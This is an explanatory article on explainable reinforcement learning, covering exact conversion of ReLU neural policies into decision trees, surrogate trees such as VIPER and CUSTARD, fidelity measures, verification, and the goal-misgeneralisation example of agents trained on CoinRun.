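# Exact tracing of observations to actions and explanations of strategy in reinforcement learning

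## What one can ask about a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a road, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Nobody writes the rules it learns. They are usually stored in a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many thousands of adjustable numbers, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers about why a self-driving car braked.

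Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain the behaviour of trained agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, which offer different kinds of explanation. For a driving agent, one explanation may list the exact conditions under which it brakes. Another may describe how it drives in general, what it is driving towards, or which mishap in training made it cautious. Engineers can have a complete and correct list of braking conditions and still be unable to explain any of these other things.

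### Reinforcement learning in a five-cell corridor

A small example is enough to define the terms. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with an exit at cell 4 and a coin in one of the cells. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which consists of its own cell x and the coin's cell c. It then takes an action, left or right, which moves it one cell in that direction, except that moving left from cell 0 leaves it in place. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1, and there are no other rewards. An episode is one run from start to finish, and it ends when the agent reaches the coin or the exit.

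In the corridor, the observation covers the environment's full state, but in other environments it often covers only part. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a highway simulator with fifty other vehicles, of which the agent observes the four closest ahead.

The policy is the function by which the agent chooses an action, or a probability for each action, from an observation. Training tries to find a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted:

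G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the second, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks from cell 2 to a coin in cell 4 earns nothing on its first move and 1 on its second, so its return is 0.9.

A Q-value is the return expected after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. For an agent that otherwise always walks right, the Q-value of "right" in cell 2 is 0.9. The Q-value of "left" is 0.729, because the detour delays the reward until the fourth move.

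A table could hold every Q-value for the corridor, but there are far too many possible camera images for a table, so a network replaces it. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the two most prominent designs. A deep Q-network takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for every action at once, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that outputs the action probabilities directly. The difference matters for explaining an agent's choices because a Q-network contains an estimate of what each action will bring, whereas a policy trained with PPO needs such estimates only during training and can then run on the probabilities alone.

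### Two agents with the same training record

Suppose the coin lies in cell 4 in every training episode, and the agent starts in any of cells 0 to 3. Agent A always moves right, and agent B moves towards the coin. In training they take the same action on every observation and collect the same return, so we cannot distinguish them by watching their behaviour there.

When the coin is in cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 3, agent B steps left twice and collects the coin, while agent A walks to the exit and earns nothing. The two agents sometimes act alike, because agent A picks up any coin in its path. The agent has a move to make on 16 observations, four of which occur in training. Of the other twelve, the agents disagree on the six in which the coin is to the agent's left.

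The corridor is a simplified version of a real experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When it was placed at random instead, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end as competently as before. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

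They also had to allow for coins that an agent hits by accident, as agent A does. A policy that could not see the coin would have missed it even more often than the trained agent did, so the trained agent was perhaps mostly like agent A and slightly like agent B. The outcome also depended on the training levels, and it improved greatly when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

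### Exact mappings, surrogates and strategies

An explanation has exact traceability if it gives the policy's own action for every possible observation and shows the conditions that lead to it. For agent A, the rule "move right" is enough. Agent B needs a decision tree, which is a series of tests on the observation that ends in an action. Its tree has only one test, whether c is greater than x, and the agent moves right if it is and left if it isn't. Because an exact mapping also covers observations that never came up in training, it distinguishes agent A from agent B.

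A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate a policy, and it may disagree with the policy on some observations. Suppose someone records agent B in training and fits the smallest tree that reproduces the record. The record contains only moves to the right, so the smallest tree is "move right", which is agent A's rule. Fidelity is how often an explanation or surrogate agrees with the policy over a stated set of observations. This surrogate's fidelity is 100% on the four training observations but 62.5% on all sixteen, so a fidelity figure is nearly meaningless without its set of observations.

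The literature also uses "fidelity" more loosely. Cheng and colleagues define it as how closely an explanation reflects the agent's true policy or behaviour. In the common test they describe, researchers remove the features or moments that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. This test doesn't compare actions, so a high score shows that the marked features or moments matter to performance, but not that the explanation can reproduce every action.

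A strategy explanation describes a pattern of behaviour across many situations, in terms a person can use. "It goes to the right-hand end" and "it goes to the coin" are strategy explanations. In the corridor, they are about as short as the exact rules and almost as precise, but only because the corridor is tiny. For a policy that drives a car, the exact rules may run to many pages, while a sentence such as "it keeps well clear of pedestrians" is easy to grasp but will be false in some situations. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) treats reliability and interpretability as separate objectives that tend to conflict. The extremes it describes are a detailed breakdown of a model's code and a simplified description that may mislead.

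### Four questions

Someone who watches agent A walk away from a coin can want to know four different things.

With an exact mapping from observations to actions, one can fully determine which conditions produce a given action. Agent A moves right on any observation, regardless of the coin's position. Agent B would have moved right if and only if the coin had been to its right.

A strategy explanation answers the question of what the agent does in general, so it has to hold across many episodes. Someone must decide which regularities to mention and how many exceptions to allow, because the policy itself does not determine either.

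Explanations of why a policy acts as it does cite a goal, an expected outcome, or a contrast with another action. An exact rule for the policy's actions may not establish any of these. The rule "move right" fits an agent whose goal is the exit, an agent heading for the place where coins have always been, and an agent with no goal that anyone could usefully name. The rule also omits the returns the agent expects and whether those expectations are correct. Suppose that agent A runs on a Q-network which, in cell 3, outputs 1 for "right" and 0.81 for "left" wherever the coin lies. These estimates are correct when the coin is in cell 4 and wrong when it is in cell 1, but in both cases the agent moves right because the estimated return is higher for that action.

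One can ask how a policy came to behave as it does. The answer lies in its training, which the finished policy need not record. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders and insects. To explain how it learned that spiders have eight legs, the program would need a model of its own learning, separate from the model it uses for sorting.

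*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026), for example, asks why a driving agent braked and steered left rather than driving straight on with the throttle open. In training episode 435, the agent had driven straight on in the same situation and left the road. Replaying the training log without the resulting update switched the agent's preference to driving straight on. A list of the conditions under which the agent brakes would not have identified episode 435.

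An agent's training history also matters for predicting its behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. In 276 test environments, each with a pair of objects that had never appeared together in training, the agents still favoured features of the first target, even features that the second target lacked. Two agents with the same latest task can therefore behave differently in a new maze because their earlier training differed.

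### How people explain behaviour

People who ask "why" seldom want a full list of causes. Miller surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and lists as the first major finding that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), even when they don't mention the foil. In questions about a learned policy, the fact is the action it took and the foil is another action it could have taken.

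Which causes are relevant depends on the foil. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a barn that burns down. "Because there was oxygen in it" is correct but useless, since the owner wants to know why this barn burned and the neighbours' barns did not. Rachum and colleagues adopt the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that an explanation should cite a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from the history of the foil.

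In the corridor, agent A moved right rather than left, towards the coin, because its rule takes no account of c. The coin's constant position in cell 4 during training cannot explain why training produced agent A rather than agent B, because the coin was always in cell 4 for agent B too. Under Lipton's rule, the explanation would have to cite something that differed between the two training histories, such as the design of the network or the random numbers it started from.

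People also explain things by their purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, splits "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Ball bearings are round because a designer needed them to be, whereas planets are round because of physics and their roundness has no purpose. For human action, the psychologist Bertram Malle makes a finer distinction between a person's reasons and the causal history that gave rise to those reasons. In an example from Knobe and Malle, Jessie punishes her son because he broke a window, which is her reason. She may also be a tyrant, but that belongs to the causal history because it is not part of her own thinking. The same distinction applies between asking why an agent acts as it does and asking how it came to act that way.

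People's preferences among explanations carry over to machines. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 54 people explained what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenes, and 382 others rated the explanations. Raters preferred explanations that named a purpose to those that described how a change in the scene would have changed the action. The more purpose they saw in an explanation, the better they judged it. Participants mentioned mental states as readily for a self-driving car as for a human driver.

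Ratings are evidence of what people find satisfying, but they do not show that the vehicle had the purpose in question. Miller cautions that even in humans, beliefs, desires and intentions may not be what causes behaviour, though people use them to model and predict each other. The doubt is greater for a network, so an explanation that cites a goal needs evidence beyond sounding right.

### Where the research has gone

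Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of the field and sorted the papers by what each sets out to explain.

| What the method explains | Typical question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did the agent do this at this step? | 105 |
| One trajectory (the course of a single episode) | Which steps decided how the episode went? | 11 |
| The whole policy | How does the agent decide in general? | 192 |
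| The objective | What is the agent optimising? | 3 |
| The learning | How did the policy come to be as it is? | 17 |

Nine papers in ten concern a single action or the whole policy. Objectives and learning together account for only 20 of the 328. The imbalance is probably real, but the counts exaggerate it. Only one of the three surveys has a heading for objectives and only one has a heading for learning, so the others had no category for such work. Many papers also don't state their target explicitly, and another reader might sort them differently. Rachum and colleagues also object that none of the five rows fits a recurring pattern of action, for which they propose a numerical measure.

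The rows also don't match the four questions. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) compares four well-known methods. A saliency map marks the pixels that drove one action, which partly answers the question about conditions. Reward decomposition splits an expected value into components, such as speed and safety, which helps explain why the agent preferred the action. The table counts both as explanations of an action. HIGHLIGHTS picks out short video clips of an agent's most important moments, which give a viewer an idea of its strategy. VIPER turns a whole policy into a readable decision tree.

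The same paper points out that researchers judge such methods by different ideas of understanding. Some ask people whether they feel satisfied. Others measure whether a simpler model gives similar results, or whether people can predict what the agent will do. The paper proposes testing whether the explanation helps someone repair a broken agent. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For instance, the tree fitted to agent B's training record predicts every training move correctly but would mislead anyone predicting what happens when the coin moves.

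Most work on whole policies has aimed to make the policy itself readable. Saulières counts 54 papers that train an agent whose policy is understandable from the start, as a set of rules, a tree or a program, and 34 that fit a surrogate to a policy that is not. Half of the surrogates are decision trees. A fitted tree can always differ from the network on an observation that nobody tested. Exact conversion rules this out by rewriting the trained network as another model, usually a decision tree, that computes the same function.

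## Rewriting a neural policy exactly as a decision tree

A neural network of the most common kind can be converted exactly because it amounts to a large collection of simple formulas, each valid for its own set of observations. A decision tree can sort an observation into the right set and apply that set's formula. The difficulty is that the number of sets may be enormous.

### Why the network is linear in pieces

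A hidden neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. In many networks this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A neuron is on if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. An observation's activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off. For all observations with the same pattern, the network applies the same nested weighted sums, which combine into a single weighted sum of the observation's values.

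Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. When x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the first two hidden neurons are off and the third computes x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2, which is 1.75. The output neuron multiplies this by 1.2 and adds 1.4, which makes 3.5. Substituting one formula into the other gives

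output = 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84

and this holds for every input with the same activation pattern. Other patterns have other formulas.

In a network with two inputs, a straight line separates the inputs that switch a first-layer hidden neuron on from those that leave it off. With more inputs, the boundary is a flat surface. A later neuron's boundary is also flat within each region formed by the earlier layers, but it can bend where two regions meet. Each activation pattern therefore belongs to a flat-sided region of the input space, and *AffineLens* (2026) includes a proof that the network is affine (linear plus a constant) on every such region.

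A tree can find the region by testing the neurons one after another. Each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with zero, and trees with such tests are called oblique. Most decision trees instead test a single input at each node, such as whether the velocity is above 0.1. Orfanos and Lelis give every neuron its own level of the tree and prove that the result is equivalent to the network. With n hidden neurons, a full tree of this kind has 2ⁿ leaves, or about 18 quintillion for 64 neurons. Most of these leaves are useless because no input can reach them. For example, if one neuron is on when x > 0 and another when x > 1, the second can never be on while the first is off.

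### Splitting only where the network does

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid building the unreachable branches. Their algorithm applies to policies with a finite list of actions, where the network has one output per action and the agent takes the action with the largest output. Deep Q-networks work this way, as do networks trained with PPO if the agent always takes the most probable action. If the agent samples its actions instead, the tree gives only the most probable one.

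The algorithm starts at the root with the set of all inputs and tracks which inputs can reach each node. At every node, it tries three rules in order.

1. It looks for a hidden neuron, earliest layer first, that is on for some of the inputs reaching the node and off for others. If there is one, the node splits on the sign of that neuron's sum.
2. If there is none, every hidden neuron is settled and each output is a single linear formula. The algorithm then looks for two outputs that can each be the largest for some input at the node, and splits on the difference between them.
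3. If the same output is the largest for every input at the node, the node becomes a leaf with that action.

Each rule depends on whether a set is empty. Each test on the path down the tree adds one linear inequality, so the set is empty if no point satisfies all of them. Checking this means solving a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. If the set is empty, the algorithm doesn't create the branch.

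Chang and colleagues call the result a soft decision tree, a term for trees whose nodes compute a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. But each node in their trees compares this value with 0.5 and sends the input entirely to one side, as in an ordinary decision tree.

### A network with one hidden neuron

The paper's worked example has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron and three outputs. The hidden neuron computes h = ReLU(x₁), which does not depend on x₀. The three outputs are 0.001, 0 and h.

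At the root, x₁ may be positive or not, so the first rule applies and the tree splits at x₁ = 0. When x₁ ≤ 0, the neuron is off and the outputs are 0.001, 0 and 0. The first output is the largest, so this branch ends in a leaf with action 1.

On the other side the neuron is on and the outputs are 0.001, 0 and x₁. Now either the first or the third can be the largest, and the second rule splits the node at x₁ = 0.001. Below or at that value the tree gives action 1, because ties go to the lower number. Above it the tree gives action 3. The finished tree has three leaves:

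| Inputs | Outputs 1, 2, 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0 | 0.001, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 < x₁ ≤ 0.001 | 0.001, 0, x₁ | 1 |
| x₁ > 0.001 | 0.001, 0, x₁ | 3 |

The tree clearly shows that the network never takes action 2 and that x₀ has no influence. It could be shorter, because the first two leaves give the same action, so a single test of whether x₁ exceeds 0.001 would be enough.

Chang and colleagues also use a controller of this shape for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. The controller's two inputs are the car's position and velocity, and its three actions are to push left, idle or push right. If the example were such a controller, it would push right when the car is already rolling right and push left otherwise. This rule produces the well-known strategy of rocking back and forth to build up speed. The tree contains the rule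 but doesn't show that following it builds up speed, because that depends on the hill as well as on the policy.

### The same action on every input

The equivalence theorem states that the network and its tree choose the same action for every list of real numbers of the right input length. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Each leaf fixes every neuron in the first hidden layer as on or off, so the tree's formulas for that layer match the network's values. The formulas for the second layer use these values, so they match too, and so on up to the outputs. Since the leaves cover all inputs without overlapping, and both models break ties in the same way, the network and tree always agree. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A computer rounds its numbers, so the two programs could disagree on an input that lies almost exactly on a border.

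The two agents in the corridor show why agreement on every input matters. Suppose each runs on a network with one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(c − x), where c is the coin's cell and x is the agent's. Agent B's network outputs 0.5 for "left" and h for "right". Agent A's outputs 0 for "left" and h + 1 for "right". In training, the coin is always to the agent's right, so c − x is at least 1 and both agents move right.

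Agent B's tree has three leaves, as in the example above. It gives "left" when c − x ≤ 0, "left" when c − x is above 0 but no more than 0.5, and "right" otherwise. Agent A's tree splits on the same neuron but gives "right" on both sides. We can therefore compare the trees to predict, without moving the coin, that the agents will act differently when the coin is to the left.

The trees also contain some clutter. Agent B's middle leaf is for coins less than half a cell away, which don't exist in the corridor. Agent A's tree tests the coin's position even though the result doesn't affect the action, which could lead a hasty reader to think the agent is looking for the coin. Merging leaves that give the same action removes both problems.

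A recording of an agent's behaviour is also exact, but it contains no information about states the agent never visited. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) gives the example of CartPole, a test problem in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The full record of a single run has about 97,646 steps, all of them correct, but it covers only the states reached in that run.

### How large the tree can get

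Chang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of nodes. For a network with n inputs, m outputs and hidden layers of widths w₁, w₂, and so on, the limit is

2ᵐ × S(w₁) × S(w₂) × …

where S(w) = C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n), and C(w, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of w. S(w) is the largest number of pieces into which w flat cuts can divide a space with n dimensions. Three straight lines, for example, divide a plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces, whereas three neurons have eight conceivable activation patterns.

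If the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed, the limit on the number of nodes is polynomial in the width of the layers. With n inputs and H hidden layers of width w, it grows roughly as w to the power n × H. This is much slower than exponential growth in the number of neurons, but the exponent increases with every input and every layer. For a MountainCar controller with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs, the limit is about 2.2 million nodes. For a CartPole controller with the same hidden layers but four inputs and two outputs, it is 6.9 billion. Doubling the width of both layers multiplies the first limit by about 16 and the second by about 256.

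When there are at least as many inputs as neurons in a layer, S(w) equals 2ʷ, so the polynomial limit is no lower than the number of conceivable patterns. This is normal for an agent that sees images, such as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Nobody could have built a complete tree for that agent, although such a tree would have contained its response to a misplaced coin before anyone tried the experiment.

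These are upper limits, and actual trees can be much smaller. Chang and colleagues converted each of their MountainCar and CartPole controllers in under 60 seconds. Pruning saved proportionally more in networks with more layers. The CartPole trees still grew faster than the MountainCar trees, which the paper attributes to CartPole having more inputs.

The best published node counts come from outside reinforcement learning. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a conversion method called RENTT and applies it to supervised tasks, in which a network learns from examples with known answers.

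| Task | Neurons in the two hidden layers | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one number | 8 and 4 | 39 |
| Weighted sum of three numbers | 8 and 4 | 48 |
| Iris (species of flower from four measurements) | 8 and 4 | 114 |
| Car Evaluation (acceptability of a car from six features) | 8 and 4 | 398 |
| Forest Cover Type (type of forest from 54 features) | 64 and 32 | 7,638,684 |

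The last tree has about 13 nodes for every example in its dataset. The first two trees each have dozens of nodes, even though one computes an absolute value, which needs only two formulas (x and −x), and the other computes a weighted sum, which needs only one. An exact tree reproduces the switches in the network whether or not the task requires them, so its size is a poor guide to how complicated the behaviour is.

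The counts would be even higher if the trees were exact everywhere. RENTT builds branches only for activation patterns that occur in the data. On those data the tree matches the network up to rounding, but a new input with a new pattern can reach a point where the tree has no branch for it. Monke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that removing only the impossible patterns would restore full exactness but take significantly more memory and time. A tree built this way from agent B's training record would have no branch for a coin on the left, the same gap as in a surrogate fitted to that record.

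### Regions in trained policies

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) measured the regions in policies trained by reinforcement learning. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they used PPO to train simulated robots to move, with 18 network shapes of between 32 and 192 neurons. They followed each robot's path through the space of observations and counted how often it crossed from one region into another.

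Training divided the space only modestly more finely where the agent spends its time, though one might expect a larger effect because finer divisions would allow more precise control there. Along the path of the finished policy, the number of crossings rose by about 50% over the course of training. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, with a small additional increase for deeper networks. The robot's path crossed regions at a similar density when it took random actions.

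This is mostly bad news for exact conversion. If regions are about as dense on random paths as on the paths the policy follows, many leaves of a complete tree will cover situations that hardly ever arise. Counting crossings along a path also understates the total number of regions, since a path is a line through a space with many dimensions. Cohan and colleagues cite Hanin and Rolnick's theoretical result that the average number of regions in an untrained network is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs.

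Networks trained to imitate finished policies had significantly fewer crossings and a lower density of regions. Two networks trained to do the same thing can therefore divide up their inputs differently, and the corresponding trees can differ in size. The imitators' paths were also shorter, which complicates the comparison. The main tasks all involved walking, running or swimming, but a further test on landing a spacecraft showed a similar rise during training.

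The robots' actions are continuous quantities, such as how hard to turn a joint. Each leaf of an exact tree for such a policy holds a formula for the action rather than a single action, so neighbouring leaves will seldom be identical and merging them won't help much.

### Proofs about the policy

A computer can use a tree with thousands of nodes to prove things about the policy, even if a person may have no use for a tree that large. In formal verification, a program proves that a system has a stated property for every starting state in a given range, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. Chang and colleagues asked whether a MountainCar controller reaches the goal within T steps from every starting position between −0.11 and −0.1. For CartPole, they asked about the pole's angle after T steps.

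Their direct method writes all T steps as one logical formula and has a solver search for a counterexample. The formula contains a copy of the policy for each step. If the policy is a network, each copy adds a variable for every hidden neuron, with two cases, on and off. The tree needs none of these variables because it tests only the inputs. In the example with one hidden neuron, the tree's formula reduces to one comparison of x₁ with 0.001.

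Even so, the direct method could handle only short runs. On MountainCar, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) once T exceeded 38 with a one-neuron network, or 64 with the equivalent three-leaf tree. On CartPole, it ran out of time beyond 10 steps for every controller, tree or network.

The larger gains came from a second method, which works out where the system can be after one or two steps, encloses those states in a rectangle and continues from there. The rectangle usually includes some states the system can't reach, so the method may fail to prove a true property, but it runs much faster. With this method, the trees made verification up to 21 times faster for MountainCar over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for CartPole over 25 steps. The speedup grew with the number of layers in the network.

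Both figures are maxima from two small test problems, and the gain was much smaller in the problem with more inputs. Still, they show that conversion can be worthwhile even if nobody reads the tree. Chang and colleagues suggest verifying the tree but using the network to control the system, because the tree takes longer to produce an action as the network gets deeper. The equivalence theorem justifies applying the tree's verification results to the network.

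### Exact answers without the whole tree

More recent work on policies often avoids building the complete tree. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) start with one observation and describe only the region around it. They record which neurons are on, write down the inequalities that define the region, and add the condition that the chosen action's output is larger than all the others. They then use linear programs to remove every inequality that follows from the rest. As long as the remaining inequalities hold, the policy is certain to take the same action.

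The list is exact, but it is a sufficient condition and not a necessary one, because the policy may well take the same action in the next region, which has a different list. Woods and colleagues consider a complete decomposition generally infeasible even for small networks. Chang's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for controllers with two or four inputs, but it is a fair assessment for most others.

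An even simpler method works if the observations are whole numbers within fixed limits. *BehaVerify* (2026) is a tool for verifying behaviour trees, which are hand-designed structures for controlling robots and similar systems. Some of these trees include a neural network. The tool runs the network on every combination of input values and writes the results into a table, which a verification program can then use in place of the network. For the corridor, the table would have 25 rows, one for each pair of cells. The number of rows doesn't depend on the size of the network, but each input multiplies it by the number of values that input can take. Four inputs with 100 possible values each require 100 million rows. The table is exact, but each row covers only one observation, so readers have to work out any general conditions themselves.

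Researchers who build exact trees acknowledge that a person can learn little from reading one. Monke and colleagues describe theirs as "too complex to understand" because every test combines many inputs, and they propose summarising the trees by the importance of each input. In the region from Orfanos and Lelis's example, raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by 1.2, which is the effect of x₁. At x₁ = 0.5, its contribution is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Both numbers come directly from the leaf's formula, without approximation, but they apply only within that region. Such numbers may not help users, and Monke and colleagues leave the user study to future work.

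An exact tree can also be used to check other explanations. Monke and colleagues applied common methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate each input's importance from the model's responses, to both a network and its equivalent tree. The two models compute the same function, so the estimates should match, but on several classification tasks they differed by more than 200%. Part of the discrepancy may be an artefact, because many importance values were close to zero and small differences between them look large as percentages.

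A converted tree also represents the network at one point in training. Seidel and Borghoff (2025) point out in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* that further training changes the network's weights and so may change the equivalent tree. Converting the network at several stages and comparing the trees would show when a rule appeared, but not why.

The remaining option is to keep the policy small enough to read. Orfanos and Lelis convert only the network that chooses the actions, which they deliberately keep small. A second, larger network estimates returns during training and does not need to be converted. The resulting tree reproduces the policy exactly, whereas trees fitted by imitation only approximate it and can also earn less reward. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) found this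 loss of reward on two simulated walking and running tasks, even with trees of up to 1,024 leaves.

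## Policies learned as trees, rules or programs

A surrogate tree only approximates the network it imitates. Readers can trace each of the tree's actions exactly to the tests that led to it, but the trace is wrong about the network wherever the two act differently. Engineers can avoid this error by discarding the network and letting the tree choose the agent's actions. Such a tree policy is exactly traceable without any conversion, but the agent then makes the tree's mistakes and may earn a lower return than it would with the network.

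In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found one such mistake. They trained a network on a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle stops a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen, and fitted a tree with 31 nodes to it. Both played perfectly in test games. Using a solver, they then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree could make the paddle oscillate and miss. The network handled this case correctly, so a trace of the tree's moves there would have explained the tree's behavior but given a wrong account of the network's. Since they could read and edit the tree, they added one test at the top and proved that the repaired version never loses. They had no way of knowing whether the network made mistakes in other cases.

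Two surrogates of the same network can also differ in which inputs matter. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) trained trees to imitate agents on standard test problems, repeating each setting five times. The trees differed markedly between runs in structure and in the importance of each input. Fidelity doesn't measure these differences, because two trees can match the network equally often while using different tests.

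### Imitating a network with VIPER

The simplest way to get a tree is to record the network's play and fit a tree to the record. But once the tree makes a mistake, it may reach situations that the record doesn't contain. An older method called DAGGER therefore lets the tree play, looks up the network's action for every situation the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, repeats the same loop but selects each example with a probability proportional to

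w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the return from state s if the agent follows the network, and min Q(s, a) is the Q-value of the worst action. The weight is large in states where the worst action would greatly reduce the return. Networks trained with PPO have no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithms of their action probabilities instead.

For example, agent B in the corridor moves towards the coin. In cell 2 with the coin in cell 4, moving right is worth 0.9 and moving left 0.729, so the weight is 0.171. In cell 3 with the coin in cell 1, moving left is worth 0.9, but moving right ends the episode with nothing, so the weight is 0.9. VIPER selects the second example about five times as often, so a tree too small to get every example right will tend to get that one right.

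Bastani and colleagues also construct a case in which fidelity predicts return poorly. In a row of cells, the network moves left and then steps down to a large reward just before the end of the row. A policy that always moves left agrees with the network at every step but one and receives no reward, while a policy that always moves right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches another reward that is nearly as large.

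The weighting made trees much smaller. On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967. A cart-pole controller needed only three nodes (one test and two leaves). For a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls VIPER trees explainable, because one can always compute the rules behind an action, but not interpretable when they are deep, because nobody could work through them by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees aren't the smallest possible and that a better trade-off between size and performance can be achieved.

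### Adding tests to the decision problem

The best strategy for a network may be a bad one for a small tree. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, illustrate this with a three-lane road. One lane gives slightly less reward, and the other two have scattered potholes. A network can learn where the potholes are and swerve around them, but a shallow tree doesn't have enough tests for that and gets more reward by staying in the lower-reward lane. VIPER trained shallow trees to copy the swerving, and they got little reward.

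Topin and colleagues' own method, CUSTARD, trains the tree on the task itself. It changes the decision problem so that the agent has to find out about its situation one test at a time. In the corridor, each decision would go as follows:

1. The agent starts out knowing only the limits of each input, so its own cell x and the coin's cell c could be anywhere in the corridor.
2. It can take an information-gathering action, such as testing whether x is at most 1. The result narrows the limits on x. Nothing in the corridor moves, and the agent pays a small penalty.
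3. It can test again or make an ordinary move. After a move, the limits go back to their widest values.

The policy's only input is the current limits, so every such policy is equivalent to a tree. To extract the tree, one starts with the widest limits and looks up the policy's choice. A test becomes a node, and one repeats the procedure for both of its results. A move becomes a leaf. For agent B, the extracted tree could test x first and then c:

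| Agent's cell | Coin's cell | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | left |
| 0 or 1 | 1 to 4 | right |
| 2 or 3 | 0 to 2 | left |
| 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | right |

These four paths give agent B's action on all 16 observations. The tree needs three tests instead of the single comparison of c with x because each test in CUSTARD, as in VIPER, uses only one input.

CUSTARD still uses neural networks to learn the policy. One network uses only the limits to choose tests and moves, while another receives the full state and helps estimate returns. Neither network is needed after training, because the tree reproduces the learned policy exactly. In Topin and colleagues' experiments, CUSTARD trees of depth two scored between 198.7 and 200 out of 200 on CartPole, where VIPER scored 200. On a task about crafting items in the right order, CUSTARD's trees did about as well as VIPER's but had a depth of around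 four instead of six.

### Why such trees are hard to train

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, repeated the CartPole experiment and got much worse results. The best variant based on PPO averaged 139 out of 200, and the best based on deep Q-networks averaged 53. Many runs produced useless trees that always made the same move or kept testing without ever choosing one. Topin and colleagues had not described how they limited the depth of the trees, so Kohler and colleagues tried several methods. The original code may have used a better one.

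They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on such details. CUSTARD deliberately makes the problem partially observable, meaning that the policy can't see the full state, because a policy that could see it would have no reason to test anything. The policy also has no memory apart from the current limits, and it must always make the same choice for the same limits, or it wouldn't correspond to an ordinary tree. Training the tree therefore amounts to finding the best deterministic, memoryless policy for a partially observable problem. This is NP-hard even when the environment's workings are fully known, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

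In an ordinary problem, Q-learning can improve the choice in each state separately, and together these changes improve the whole policy. Here they may not, because the agent begins every decision with the same widest limits, whichever cell it is in, and so must begin with the same test. The value of that test depends on how often the agent is in each cell, which depends on the moves at the leaves, so changing one leaf can change the value of the test at the root. The best memoryless policy may also be a random one, which an ordinary tree can't represent.

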